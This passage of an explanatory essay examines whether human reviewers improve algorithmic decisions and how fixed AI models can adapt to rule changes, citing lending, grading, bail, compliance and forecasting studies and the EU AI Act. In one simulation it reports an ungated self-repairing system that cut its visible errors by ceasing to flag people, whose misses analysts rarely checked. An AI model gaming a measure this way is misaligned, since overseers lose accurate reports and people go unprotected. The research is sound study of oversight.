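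Some evidence from lending favours reviewers. Irlenbusch reports that Wang and colleagues (2026) found people improved loan evaluations when they successfully corrected an algorithm's bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information and could question the advice. But successful corrections improve decisions almost by definition. A bank deciding whether to keep its reviewers would also need to know how many good recommendations they rejected.

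### When reviewers accept too much

The graders, inspectors and judges all had good algorithms and overrode them too often. Reviewers can also fail by approving bad outputs. Irlenbusch describes research by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) in which people followed AI advice even when it contradicted other information in front of them. In another 2024 study, Chevrier and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow poor advice when it came from an algorithm than from a person, and that they earned less as a result.

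Requiring people to approve each step does not guarantee that they check it. For *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built a tool that helps researchers write systematic reviews of scientific literature. It drafts research questions, searches for papers and writes a report. Users must approve the search, select the papers and validate the report, but they can pass each checkpoint with a single confirmation.

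Sixty-three people, mainly software engineering students and researchers, used the tool for about 15 minutes and then rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports without further human checking. On a 5-point scale, 22 chose 4 or 5, 22 chose the midpoint, and 19 chose 1 or 2. Islam and colleagues conclude that about a third would accept unchecked output.

This may overstate the problem. In the video experiment by Chiatti and colleagues, most people who reported high trust still chose to check. Islam and colleagues did not observe whether anyone checked. But nobody in their study had to finish a real review, and tired researchers with a deadline might check less than they expect to. People who identified as researchers gave high ratings less often than the others (30% against 43.5%), but with so few participants the difference could be due to chance.

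### Green's objection to oversight rules

If reviewers often fail, a law that requires them could do harm. Ben Green made this argument in a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He cites evidence that people are generally unable to do what oversight rules expect of them. They follow bad recommendations, reject good ones, and struggle to tell the two apart. Yet requiring oversight, he argues, makes an algorithm look safe. Governments can then adopt flawed or controversial systems that they would otherwise have to fix or abandon, and when something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the official who was supposed to prevent it.

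Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that people can oversee it effectively before relying on them to do so. He then wants the public to be able to examine the justification and the evidence. He does not conclude that governments should remove the humans and keep the algorithms.

In *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, Yang and Ma (2026) cite Green, among others, for the finding that oversight often becomes a matter of procedure, especially when a system's outputs sound fluent or authoritative.

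The field evidence supports only part of Green's argument. It shows that reviewers often judge badly when to override, but mainly with algorithms that performed better than they did. Green is most worried about flawed systems, and even a mediocre reviewer can improve those, as the official did with the system that was right 70% of the time. But she improved it by catching 40% of its errors, and a reviewer who approves everything would not improve it at all.

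Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment gives some indirect support to his claim that oversight makes bad systems acceptable, because even an official who usually followed the algorithm made it seem slightly fairer. But it would take a different study to find out whether governments adopt worse systems because they can promise human oversight.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, lending, education and migration. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Besides overriding outputs and guarding against relying on them too much, overseers must, in proportion to the risk, be able to:

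- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, at least two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Another article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

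These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

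The article partly addresses Green's criticism by requiring overseers who understand the system and have the power to stop it. But it sets no minimum share of errors for them to catch and does not require anyone to compare their decisions with the system's. The official in the benefit example could meet all these requirements and still make the decisions less accurate.

### Can better conditions make review work?

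Defenders of human review can reply that many reviewers fail because organisations give them an impossible job. Irlenbusch writes that oversight can correct an algorithm's errors only when people have additional relevant information, a reason to use it and the authority to challenge the system. Some remedies have stronger evidence than others.

Redesigning the work looks the most promising. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when both did all of it. This is only an association, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. In 2022 research summarised by Irlenbusch, Fügener and colleagues found that people and AI together could outperform AI alone if the AI chose which cases to pass to a person. When people chose, they did badly because they could not tell which cases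 were difficult for them. A benefits agency could apply this by sending officials only the refusals its system is least certain about, instead of all 1,000.

A system can also make reviewers think before they agree. Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of doing this in 2021. According to Islam and colleagues, these measures reduced overreliance, but people found them less useful than quicker interfaces. Islam and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, making people open a cited source or confirm particular claims at the stages where a mistake would matter most.

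Yang and Ma propose adjusting a chatbot's warnings to what its user knows, so that a computer scientist would see few warnings about programming and many about medicine. In their trial, the system gave extra warnings on 1 of 30 computing questions when the user's profile listed computing as a strength, and on all 30 when it listed computing as a weakness. The trial had no human participants, so it shows that software can follow such a profile but not that the warnings would help people catch more errors.

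Adding reviewers may help less than expected. Fügener and colleagues found in 2021 that working with AI made individuals more accurate but also made their judgements more alike, so groups gained less from pooling them. Two officers who check the same AI match may share the same mistake, which would make the AI Act's two-person check for remote identification less effective.

Giving reviewers more time is a weaker remedy by itself. Jung and Seiter found in 2021 that people under time pressure became less confident in their own forecasts and relied more on an algorithm. Hurried reviewers would therefore probably catch fewer errors but also overturn fewer correct outputs, which could be an improvement if the system is very accurate. In Ghana, the graders who saw GPT-4's grades spent longer on each answer but did not select significantly better candidates.

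Reviewers can't correct a decision without the authority to change it. The inspectors and judges had plenty of authority, but most of the judges used it badly. The bail study suggests giving more authority to people whose overrides have turned out well. A court would need many cases to identify these people, since a judge can be right several times in a row by luck. Investors have a similar problem. In a 2023 study by Germann and Merkle, as summarized by Irlenbusch, people struggled to tell skill from luck when choosing whom to trust with their money.

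Telling reviewers how well they perform seems more useful than teaching them the rules. The Ghanaian graders had training and a detailed rubric, yet they disagreed with each other on more than half of the answers. In the hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, giving people feedback on their own accuracy improved their decisions about when to delegate. Regularly telling reviewers which of their overrides were right might help in the same way, at least where the organisation can find out.

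### Losing the skill to review

Even a good reviewer may get worse over time, because someone who mostly approves an AI system's work gets less practice at doing the work unaided and may lose the ability to recognise the system's mistakes. If the official in the benefit example came to catch only 20% of wrong refusals instead of 40%, and still overturned 5% of the right ones, the net loss from her review would grow from 5 decisions to 25. Overall accuracy would fall only from 89.5% to 87.5%, so the agency might not notice.

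The experiment in Ghana shows how this could begin. Graders knew from the start of each application whether they would see GPT-4's grades. When they expected to see them, they spent about 10% less time on their own first reading of the answers. They put in less effort, but the experiment doesn't show that they became worse at judging essays. Over several years, though, reading less carefully could leave graders with less practice.

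Irlenbusch summarises mixed findings on how AI affects students' learning. Fischer, Rau and Rilke found in 2025 that unrestricted access to an AI tutor raised test performance by 0.23 standard deviations without reducing students' reading effort. Hausman and colleagues, also in 2025, found that grades rose in university courses where AI could help with the work, but warned of gaps in students' knowledge. Neither study settles the question for reviewers, because a student using a tutor to learn something new is in a different position from a professional who stops using a skill they already have.

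The large analyses of human and AI performance don't show what happens to people's skills over time either. Most experiments measure performance while the AI is available, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their 2026 estimates. To measure changes in skill, an organisation would have to test reviewers without AI at regular intervals, on cases with known answers, and compare them with similar staff who had continued to work unaided. It could also add a few deliberate errors to the system's outputs and count how many the reviewers caught.

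## When the rules change, must a fixed model wait for retraining?

A new law can make some of the known answers used to test reviewers wrong as soon as it takes effect, and a model that learned from past decisions will keep giving the old answers. The claim that human oversight helps a system adapt depends on people having to handle the affected cases until developers retrain the model. This is true of some systems, but there are several other ways to change what a system does, most of them faster than retraining.

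### What a rule change does

Let x stand for the facts of a case, such as an applicant's income and debts. The old rule gives the answer r1(x) and the new rule gives r2(x). A system that follows the old rule perfectly will now be wrong whenever the two disagree:

error rate after the change = P(r1(x) ≠ r2(x))

P is the probability that the old and new rules give different results for a new case. For example, if a lender has to lower its debt limit from 45% to 40% of income, its system errs only on applicants whose debt falls between the two limits and who would otherwise qualify.

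Most systems already make some mistakes under the old rule. When there are only two possible answers, a mistake on an affected case becomes correct by accident once the rule changes. If the change affects a share d of cases, and the system used to be wrong on a share e of affected and unaffected cases alike, then:

new error rate = d × (1 − e) + (1 − d) × e

With d at 8% and e at 5%, the error rate rises from 5% to 12.2%.

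A system can also get worse when the rule stays the same but different cases start to arrive. A recession might send a lender many self-employed applicants, who were rare in its model's training data. Here r1 stays correct but P changes. Researchers often call this "covariate shift" and use "concept drift" for a change in the rule. Examples of self-employed applicants would help the model with the new mix of cases. After a rule change, however, more examples from before the change only repeat the old answers. Both problems can occur at once, as when applicants pay off a credit card to get below the new debt limit.

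The old rule may still be correct for some cases. A lender that decides in April on an application from February may have to use February's limit. A system that simply replaced the old rule with the new one would make new mistakes on these older cases. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes LegalRuleML, a standard format for legal rules, which handles this by recording separately when a rule is in force, when it takes effect and when it applies.

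### A lender with a new debt limit

The method of updating a model can matter a lot. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a month, and a new debt limit changes the correct decision for 800 of them. Its model followed the old limit perfectly, and retraining takes three months.

| What the lender does | Calculation | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for the retrained model | 3 × 800 | 2,400 |
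| Has reviewers check every decision until then | 3 × 40% of 800, plus 3 × 1% of 9,200 | 960 + 276 = 1,236 |
| Edits a rule within two days | 800 × 2 ÷ 30 | about 53 |

Each month, the reviewers in the second row catch 60% of the outdated decisions but wrongly overturn 1% of the other 9,200. Overall, they halve the errors, while the edited rule removes nearly all of them.

Most of this difference comes from the three-month wait. If retraining took a week, waiting would result in only about 187 wrong decisions. Governments also tend to announce rule changes in advance, and a lender with three months' notice could have a retrained model ready on the day the change takes effect.

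The result also depends on how accurate the reviewers are. Each month they correct 480 decisions and wrongly overturn 92. If they wrongly overturned more than 5.2% of the unaffected decisions, they would introduce more errors than they corrected. The figures of 60% and 1% are guesses, and real reviewers may respond to a new rule differently.

Finally, the example assumes that staff write the new rule correctly. If their rule gave the wrong answer for 4% of all applications and nobody noticed for three months, the lender would make about 1,230 wrong decisions, almost as many as with the reviewers. A new duty to treat customers fairly would also be much harder to turn into a rule than a debt limit, which is a number, and two days would probably not be enough.

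### Five ways to update a system

| Method | What changes | Usual speed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Many or all of the model's parameters | Days to months, including the time to prepare examples | The model learns from outdated answers or loses abilities it had |
| Editing stored facts | The few parameters that most affect one fact | Minutes | The new fact does not carry over to related questions |
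| Retrieving current documents | The collection of documents that the system searches | As soon as someone updates the collection | The system does not search, or finds an old version |
| Written instructions | The text that the model reads with each case | Immediate | The model misreads the text or follows it inconsistently |
| A separate layer of rules | Conditions that an ordinary program applies around the model | Immediate, once someone has written and tested the rule | The rule is wrong, conflicts with another or cannot express the change |

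The last three methods don't change the model's parameters, so they work with a fixed model. All the methods are easy to combine. For example, a lender could put the new limit in the model's instructions today and retrain the model later.

### Retraining and editing

Andersen and Maalej (2023), in *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop*, recommend retraining a model regularly, for example every day or whenever people have labelled enough new cases. They say this helps the model keep up with changes such as new laws, slang and image resolutions. They base this advice for software developers on other publications and their own experience, and do not test how quickly a model picks up a new law.

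Preparing the training examples can take longer than the training itself. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lender that used to require applicants to be over 30 and now accepts anyone over 26. A model trained on its past decisions learns to refuse people aged 27 to 30. The lender can correct the labels on the old cases by hand, which takes a lot of work, or wait until it has made enough decisions under the new policy. If the new policy is precise enough, a program can relabel the old cases in seconds, but the lender could often apply that program directly to new applications instead of waiting for retraining.

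Retraining can be fairly quick once the examples are ready. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe a customer-service model for a food-delivery platform in Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Hong Kong and four smaller Gulf states. They retrained it five times in about ten weeks, using its own mistakes.

In the last of these rounds, the researchers had only 280 corrected decisions to train on, and two training methods failed. When they trained the model to copy the corrections, it began calling its software tools non-stop, and they abandoned that version before the full test. When they trained it to prefer each correction to the original mistake, it handed customers to human staff straight away and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases, compared with 95.17% before the update. A third method worked. The model learned from a frozen copy of itself that had read the corrections, and it passed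 94.1%. An organisation may have just as few examples in the first weeks after a rule change, so retraining too early could easily damage a working model.

Developers can edit a fact stored in a model without a large set of examples. They find the parameters that most affect one answer and adjust them until the model gives a new answer. This works better for isolated facts than for rules. A model that states the new debt limit correctly may still use the old one when it works out whether an applicant qualifies. Each further fact also needs its own edit and test.

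### Do language models apply law that is no longer in force?

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, so it may repeat law that has since changed. It may also invent a law that never existed. *norregel* (2026), a test on Norwegian law, separates these two mistakes. Each question asks for a number in force on a stated date, such as a tax rate or the amount of student support, and a program compares the answer with every value the provision has had. An outdated answer suggests that the model learned the rule and needs a current source, while a number that never applied suggests that it did not learn the rule properly.

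*NitiBench+* (2026) tests models on Thai law in 17 fields and measures how outdated knowledge affects their scores. Missing a repeal lowered a model's score by 0.79 points, about three times as much as missing an amendment (0.25 points). This is probably because the old version of an amended law often still leads to roughly the right answer, while an answer based on a repealed law may no longer have any legal basis.

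Models that searched current law recovered 0.47 of the points lost on repealed law and 0.11 of those lost on amended law. Models that had a search tool but did not use it gained nothing. The strongest models gained the most, up to 1.35 points on repealed law, because they based their answers on the text they found. A fixed model can therefore apply law newer than its training, but a search tool is not enough if the model answers from memory.

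The Thai results are also evidence against further training as a solution. Thai groups mostly build legal models by training an existing model on more Thai or legal text. According to *NitiBench+*, only one model improved after extra legal training, and it improved when it was given the statutes, not when it answered from memory. The other gains came from stronger base models and search.

Search can also make answers worse. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* describes research by Ahmed and colleagues (2026) in which outdated documents led models to abandon correct answers. Larger models did better if the researchers stated explicitly when the old evidence had stopped applying. A lender that adds the new policy to its document collection should therefore mark the old one with an end date. The old policy should stay in the collection because the lender would still need its limit for February's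 applications. *NitiBench+* also recommends keeping repealed provisions.

It is sometimes hard to tell that the law has changed at all. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), another set of test questions, includes several difficult kinds of change:

- A new act repeals only part of an earlier one.
- A new act sets different tax brackets without mentioning the old ones, which it replaces by implication.
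- An official correction alters a threshold that the original text got wrong.
- An extension keeps a law in force past the date on which it was due to expire.

Court rulings raise similar difficulties. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) uses 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision overruled the earlier one. The median case is 17,607 words long, and the overruling may take up only a small part of it. The test includes only precedents that a majority of the court explicitly overruled, not those it merely limited or discredited. *CaseFacts* (2026), a benchmark for checking legal claims, also applies its "overruled" label only to clear cases. A model could do well on both and still rely on a precedent that the courts had gradually stopped following.

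### Policies that the model reads with each case

An organisation that knows its rules can put them in the model's input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, works this way for content moderation. An ordinary moderation model learns a policy from labelled examples, so a new policy requires new labels and retraining. gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads the policy with each post and assesses whether the post breaks it. To ban gambling advertisements, a forum can add a paragraph to its policy, which then applies from the next post.

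OpenAI acknowledged that a model trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate than one that reads the policy, and that reading and reasoning about a policy for every post takes more time and computing power. A forum with a stable policy and millions of posts a day might therefore prefer a model trained on labelled examples, and use the policy-reading model for new rules.

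Instructions work the same way for chatbots and customer-service agents. They take effect immediately for every user, so a company can also change an assistant's answers overnight for political reasons.

The customer-service model that Jiang and colleagues describe is the most realistic example, because it deals with real customers while its rules keep changing. Managers revise the procedures for refunds, cancellations and complaints on their own schedule. The revised text goes into the model's input, and the model's parameters stay the same until the next retraining.

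The retraining is meant to make the model better at following whatever procedure it is given. Each training example includes the procedure that was in force when the mistake happened, even if managers have since replaced it. A refund that was right in August may be wrong under September's procedure, and the training data can include both cases. A model that memorised August's policy would get the September case wrong, so the model has to read the procedure in each example to do well on both.

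Over five rounds, the share of simulated conversations with a confirmed error fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model the company wanted to replace, had a rate of 4.60%. Customer satisfaction began 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's and ended 1.7 points above it, though chance could explain the final difference.

The model got better at customer service, but these figures don't show that it followed new procedures, because every version took the same test of 559 cases, based on a single set of procedures. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how well a model in use follows a procedure that managers revise after its training, how long a revision takes to reach a tested update, or whether mixing old and new procedures in training helps. They plan to write tests for several versions of the procedures and run each model on all of them. If a model scored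 as well on procedures revised after its training as on those it was trained on, that would be good evidence that it can follow a rule change without retraining.

### Rules outside the model

A model may misread an instruction, but an ordinary program applies "debts below 40% of income" the same way every time. Daly and colleagues built a system that combines such rules with a model's predictions. It works in three steps:

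1. A program summarises the model's behaviour as if-then rules, such as "approve if the applicant is over 30, earns more than 50,000 and has a master's degree".
2. A user changes 30 to 26, and the system stores the old and new versions.
3. When a 28-year-old applies, the system sees that she falls between the two limits. It changes her age to 31 in a copy of the application and asks the model again.

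The third step is there because the model also uses facts that the new rule leaves out, such as existing debts, and these may still justify refusing her. Approving everyone who meets the rule would ignore them. Daly and colleagues call this version a soft constraint, because the model's second answer is final. Under a hard constraint, which they suggest for cases where the law leaves no choice, the user's rule overrides the model's prediction.

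They tested both versions on four standard datasets, including one of forged banknotes and one of tic-tac-toe positions. The experiments had no human users. Instead of an expert, they used a set of rules that a program had learned from all the data to correct a model trained on only some of it. Soft constraints made the system more accurate between rounds of retraining, and they usually worked better than hard ones. Hard constraints worked better on the tic-tac-toe data, where simple rules determine every answer, and when the model was trained on only 2% of the data. In the 2% experiment, a competing method that retrained the model on newly labelled cases soon did better than the soft constraints but not the hard ones.

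This is good evidence that edited rules can improve a model without retraining it. But the right answers stayed the same, so the experiments tested whether an expert can correct a poorly informed model, not whether a lender can use edited rules to follow a new law. Daly and colleagues also assumed that no two edits would conflict, which is unlikely in an organisation where several departments write rules.

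#### A simulation with a real change of rule

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, did change the rule partway through. He simulated 23,000 alerts of the kind that a lender's compliance staff receive when the name of a company's owner matches an official list, a list of politicians or a news report. Under the old rule, the system should flag an owner who holds at least 25% through the first company in the chain of ownership. After 70% of the alerts, one of three new rules replaced it:

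- The threshold rises to 30%, 40% or 50%.
- Some kinds of match, such as minor news reports, no longer count by themselves.
- The threshold applies to the owner's effective stake, which multiplies the stakes along the chain. Someone who owns 60% of a firm that owns 30% of the borrower has an effective stake of 18%, so the system should no longer flag them.

Each rule had three levels of severity, and Akhtyamov ran each of the nine combinations ten times. At medium severity, a system that kept the old rule flagged 27% to 37% of the people it should have cleared, up from about 2%.

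The system then tried to repair itself. It could edit only its "harness", meaning the instructions and checks around a model, while the model's parameters stayed fixed. Every proposed edit had to pass two tests. It had to correct significantly more errors of the kind it targeted than it caused, and it could turn no more than 0.5% of previously correct decisions into wrong ones. Both tests used past cases that a program had relabelled under the new rule.

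For comparison, Akhtyamov ran the system without the gate, accepting any edit that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. He also ran it with a gate that still used labels from the old rule.

| | Gate with new labels | No gate | Gate with old labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 | 8,490 |
| Edits accepted | 144 | 550 | 0 |
| Accepted edits that increased errors on other past cases | 0 | 309 | 0 |
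| Runs (of 90) that ended with more than 10% of true matches missed | 0 | 49 | 0 |

Without the gate, the system often reduced visible errors by no longer flagging people. Analysts in the simulation checked every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so false alarms were easier to see than missed matches. For example, the gate rejected a proposed edit that told the system to ignore matches with official lists. The edit would have removed 287 false alarms and added only 4, but it would also have made 864 of 6,696 correct decisions wrong. In the medium-severity runs where some matches stopped counting, the system without a gate made more errors while adapting than one that never adapted (940 against 780, both measured against a system with the right rule from the start).

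With the old labels, the gate blocked every edit, including the exact correct repair, which came up 470 times, because a correct repair looks like a mistake under the old rule. Akhtyamov concludes that a person must first write the new rule as a program that can relabel past cases. The system then searches for a way to comply with that rule, and will reproduce any mistake in it.

In the same runs, the gated system made 236 excess errors, compared with 455 when staff installed the correct repair after 2,000 alerts. Akhtyamov assumed that delay, which favours the gated system. It also benefits from having past cases with the correct new labels from the moment the rule changes, as if somebody had written the new rule in advance. Staff who already had the new rule might not need to wait for 2,000 alerts before installing it.

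The simulation contained no language model. Random search proposed the edits, and the list of possible repairs always included the right one. The simulation therefore tests how well the gate chooses between repairs, not whether an AI system could invent one. Akhtyamov also warns that the absence of harmful edits is weak evidence, because he checked for harm on past cases very similar to those the gate had used. The gate could also be too strict. When the change to effective stakes was most severe, it let the system recover in only five of ten runs. All ten recovered when he raised the limit on newly wrong decisions from 0.5% to 1%.

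#### Rules that a language model writes

In *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes rules for deciding whether an AI agent may carry out an action such as sending an email. One rule might block any action that sends confidential data to someone outside the organisation. After each batch of actions, the system receives the correct decision for half of them. The language model then suggests changes to the rules, and an ordinary program rejects any set in which two rules contradict each other.

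A new rule takes effect only when enough cases support it. The system estimates how often the rule is wrong and activates it once the median estimate is 5% or less. If no case contradicts the rule, the estimate after s supporting cases is:

median error rate = 1 − 0.5^(1 ÷ (s + 1))

This falls below 5% at 13 supporting cases. A single contrary case raises the number to about 32.

VEPA reached a final F1 score of 0.86 on a mixture of three safety benchmarks, compared with 0.80 for the best competing method. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. These scores cover only the actions to which one of VEPA's active rules applied. Among cases that all the methods had previously got right, VEPA later got 3.8% wrong, compared with 6.6% to 12.7% for the others.

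However, the right answer to each case never changed. The mix of cases changed as new kinds of risk appeared, and VEPA handled that well. Its caution might become a weakness after a change in the law. Suppose 100 past cases support a rule that allows something, and a new law forbids it. By the same method of estimation, the old rule would lose its authority after about five contrary cases. But a new rule forbidding the action would have 100 old cases against it, and would need about 1,900 new ones in its favour before it took effect. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this situation. The obvious solution, which Akhtyamov reached, is for somebody to relabel the old cases.

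### Who writes and approves the new rule?

A fixed model has to wait for retraining only if the old rule is stored only in its parameters and nothing outside the model can change its answers. This is true of a credit model that learned from past approvals and sends its decisions straight to customers, but not of a chatbot that reads its company's policy or a credit model whose decisions pass through a program that enforces the debt limit. The premise of the adaptability claim is therefore too general, although the evidence against it is stronger for simple rules than for complicated ones. Some changes also require abilities the model lacks. Akhtyamov accepts that new instructions cannot supply these abilities and that developers would then have to do more engineering work.

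All the faster methods still depend on people, though not necessarily on reviewers who check individual decisions. In Daly and colleagues' design, users edited the rules. Managers write the procedures for the food-delivery service, and VEPA learns from feedback that somebody has to provide. One correct edit to a rule or procedure fixes every later decision that uses it.

Language models could take over some of the writing, but they would need checking. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites a 2026 study by Prior and colleagues in which language models merged amendments into the text of a statute. The merged text was exactly right for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. Some of the errors may have been harmless differences in wording, but a lender can't know that without reading the text.

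The law may also require approval. Article 43 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, which can include credit scoring. A provider can make changes it described in its original assessment without a new one. A change it did not foresee that affects compliance counts as a substantial modification and requires a new assessment. Akhtyamov argues that a lender could avoid new assessments for later rule changes by describing the permitted edits and the gate in advance, but no regulator has reviewed his argument. In the United States, banking regulators' April 2026 guidance on managing model risk excludes generative AI and AI agents.

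Approval takes time, but it can be worth the delay. In the lender example, the lender makes about 27 wrong decisions each day it keeps the old limit, so a five-day check of the new rule leads to about 133. If the check catches a mistake that would have affected 1% of applications, it prevents about 100 wrong decisions a month. It would prevent more wrong decisions than it causes if the mistake would otherwise have gone unnoticed for more than 40 days.

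## Does human review help a system adapt?

While a lender is checking and approving a new rule, only human reviewers can correct the decisions it affects. The claim that human review helps a system adapt therefore depends on how many outdated decisions real reviewers would catch.

A direct test would need a change in the law. An agency could randomly choose half of its offices to have staff review a fixed model's decisions, and let the model decide alone in the others. Researchers would count the wrong decisions in each group from the day the new law took effect. They would also want a third group with a model updated that day, so that they could compare review with updating the model as well as with leaving it unchanged.

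The closest studies, of forecasters, child-welfare staff and judges, offer only indirect evidence on whether human review helps a system adapt. The rules did not change for the forecasters, who dealt with changing markets, or for the child-welfare staff, who had a faulty system. In Kentucky, the bail rules changed while the risk model stayed the same, but every judge was free to depart from the new recommendations, so there was no group without human discretion for comparison.

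### The broken leg

The usual argument for letting people overrule a formula comes from a 1954 example by the psychologist Paul Meehl, retold in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024). A statistical model predicts whether people will go to the cinema. Even if the model is accurate on average, anyone who knows that a particular person has just broken a leg can predict that person's behavior better, because they will stay at home.

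When a rule changes, a reviewer knows something the model doesn't, and the change decides the answer in every case it applies to. Review is therefore more useful after a rule change than at other times, when people often mistake ordinary cases for exceptions.

Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 cases a month, and the model is wrong only when there is an exception it doesn't account for. She spots 80% of these exceptions, but she also mistakes 5% of the ordinary cases for exceptions.

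| | Normal month | Month after a rule change |
|---|---|---|
| Real exceptions | 20 | 200 |
| Correct overrides | 80% of 20 = 16 | 80% of 200 = 160 |
| Mistaken overrides | 5% of 980 = 49 | 5% of 800 = 40 |
| Share of overrides that are correct | 25% | 80% |

With the same judgement, the same person does more harm than good in a normal month, but the good she does far outweighs the harm after the change. So the finding that people tend to worsen the results of an AI system that outperforms them doesn't show that they would be useless when the rules change. But the calculation assumes that she recognises the new exceptions as easily as the old ones.

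Research on forecasting gives some reason to doubt that human review helps a system adapt. People tend to see patterns in random ups and downs and expect them to continue. Feddersen traces this partly to hindsight bias, which makes past events look more predictable than they were and so people overconfident about the next ones. In a 1993 study by O'Connor and colleagues, MBA and PhD students forecast artificial series of numbers whose level sometimes shifted. They detected the shifts more slowly than a standard formula called exponential smoothing, and they reacted to random noise.

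Exponential smoothing mixes the latest result with the previous forecast, for example:

new forecast = 0.3 × latest sales + 0.7 × previous forecast

If sales jump from 100 to 200 and stay there, the next three forecasts are 130, 151 and about 166. Nobody has to change the formula, because it takes in each new sales figure. Some systems can therefore adapt to a change without retraining or human review.

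Kremer and colleagues found in 2011 that people gave too much weight to recent results compared with the whole history, so they overreacted when conditions were stable and underreacted when they were unstable. Someone with this habit would make unnecessary corrections for years and then too few when a real change came.

These experiments are a harsh test of human adaptability, since the students had only the numbers to go on, whereas staff usually hear about a new law from their employer. In a 1998 study by Remus and colleagues, business students made good use of correct rumours about future movements and quickly recognised false ones. Participants in a 2011 study by Goodwin and colleagues did less well. They kept acting on rumours that were right only 62.5% of the time and gave the direction of a change but not its size. An official who hears that "the rules on income are getting stricter"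 similarly doesn't know how much stricter.

### Which changes to business forecasts help?

According to Feddersen, who cites 2009 research by Fildes and colleagues, most organisations produce sales or demand forecasts automatically and then adjust them by hand. In case studies, the effect of these adjustments on accuracy varies widely, and the net improvement is often small for the hours they take.

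Whether an adjustment improves a forecast depends on its size and direction. Fildes and Goodwin (2021) found that large downward adjustments at a British pharmaceutical company made forecasts more accurate, but upward adjustments, especially small ones, made them less accurate on average. In a series of studies of a British healthcare company between 1986 and 1992, Mathews and Diamantopoulos found that managers were good at picking out the forecasts that needed correcting, and that their large adjustments helped more often than their small ones. The managers' adjustments improved accuracy overall, although they were too optimistic.

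A likely reason large adjustments help more than small ones is that a planner needs definite news, such as a supply shortage, before she cuts a forecast by half, but she may add 3% because she feels hopeful. Large adjustments would then more often reflect real events missing from the model's data, though they also have more room to improve accuracy because the original forecasts were further off.

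Blattberg and Hoch (1990) found that managers' forecasts in five companies explained on average 25% of the variation that the statistical model had left unexplained. If a model explained 60% of the variation in sales, for example, the managers' forecasts would explain a further 10 percentage points. Managers and models were about equally accurate, and combining their forecasts improved on both. Sanders and Ritzman (1992) found that experienced warehouse planners beat a statistical method on products with very variable sales, but only matched it on products with steady sales. Knowledge of the particular product seems to matter most. In a study by Edmundson and colleagues (1988), knowing the industry but not the product did not make forecasts significantly better.

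People sometimes adjust forecasts for reasons other than accuracy. A manager may change a number to show that she has looked at it, or because colleagues prefer a smoother line. Departments may also push forecasts up or down to suit their own plans. Reviewers could override official decisions for similar reasons, and a new rule does not remove those reasons.

Feddersen also tested whether a better display could prevent harmful adjustments by having online workers adjust sales forecasts for the retailer Walmart. Some workers saw each forecast broken down into its trend, its weekly and yearly cycles, and the effect of events such as holidays, and they made fewer harmful changes. Workers who could adjust each of these parts separately made the changes that did the most damage overall. Participants were most satisfied with the version that had no breakdown, so their satisfaction did not show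 which design worked best.

This research only partly supports human review after a rule change. A new law is definite information that the model lacks, like the news that leads a planner to make a large adjustment to a sales forecast. But the planner sees actual sales the next month, while an official who misapplies a new law may not find out unless somebody appeals, and so may repeat the mistake for months.

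### Staff who saw the wrong risk score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses county records to predict whether each child will be placed outside the home and whether someone will call about the child again. The tool turns each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and displays only the highest score for any child in the report. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, staff need a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

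A software fault then distorted some of the scores, mainly because the tool's database queries sometimes returned zero for values that were not zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores, compared them with the scores staff had seen, and found that most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the law required staff to investigate.

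| Reports after the tool arrived | Share that staff investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports that the tool flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to close | 66% |
| Reports that it should not have flagged | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, when the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| Other reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | about 30% |

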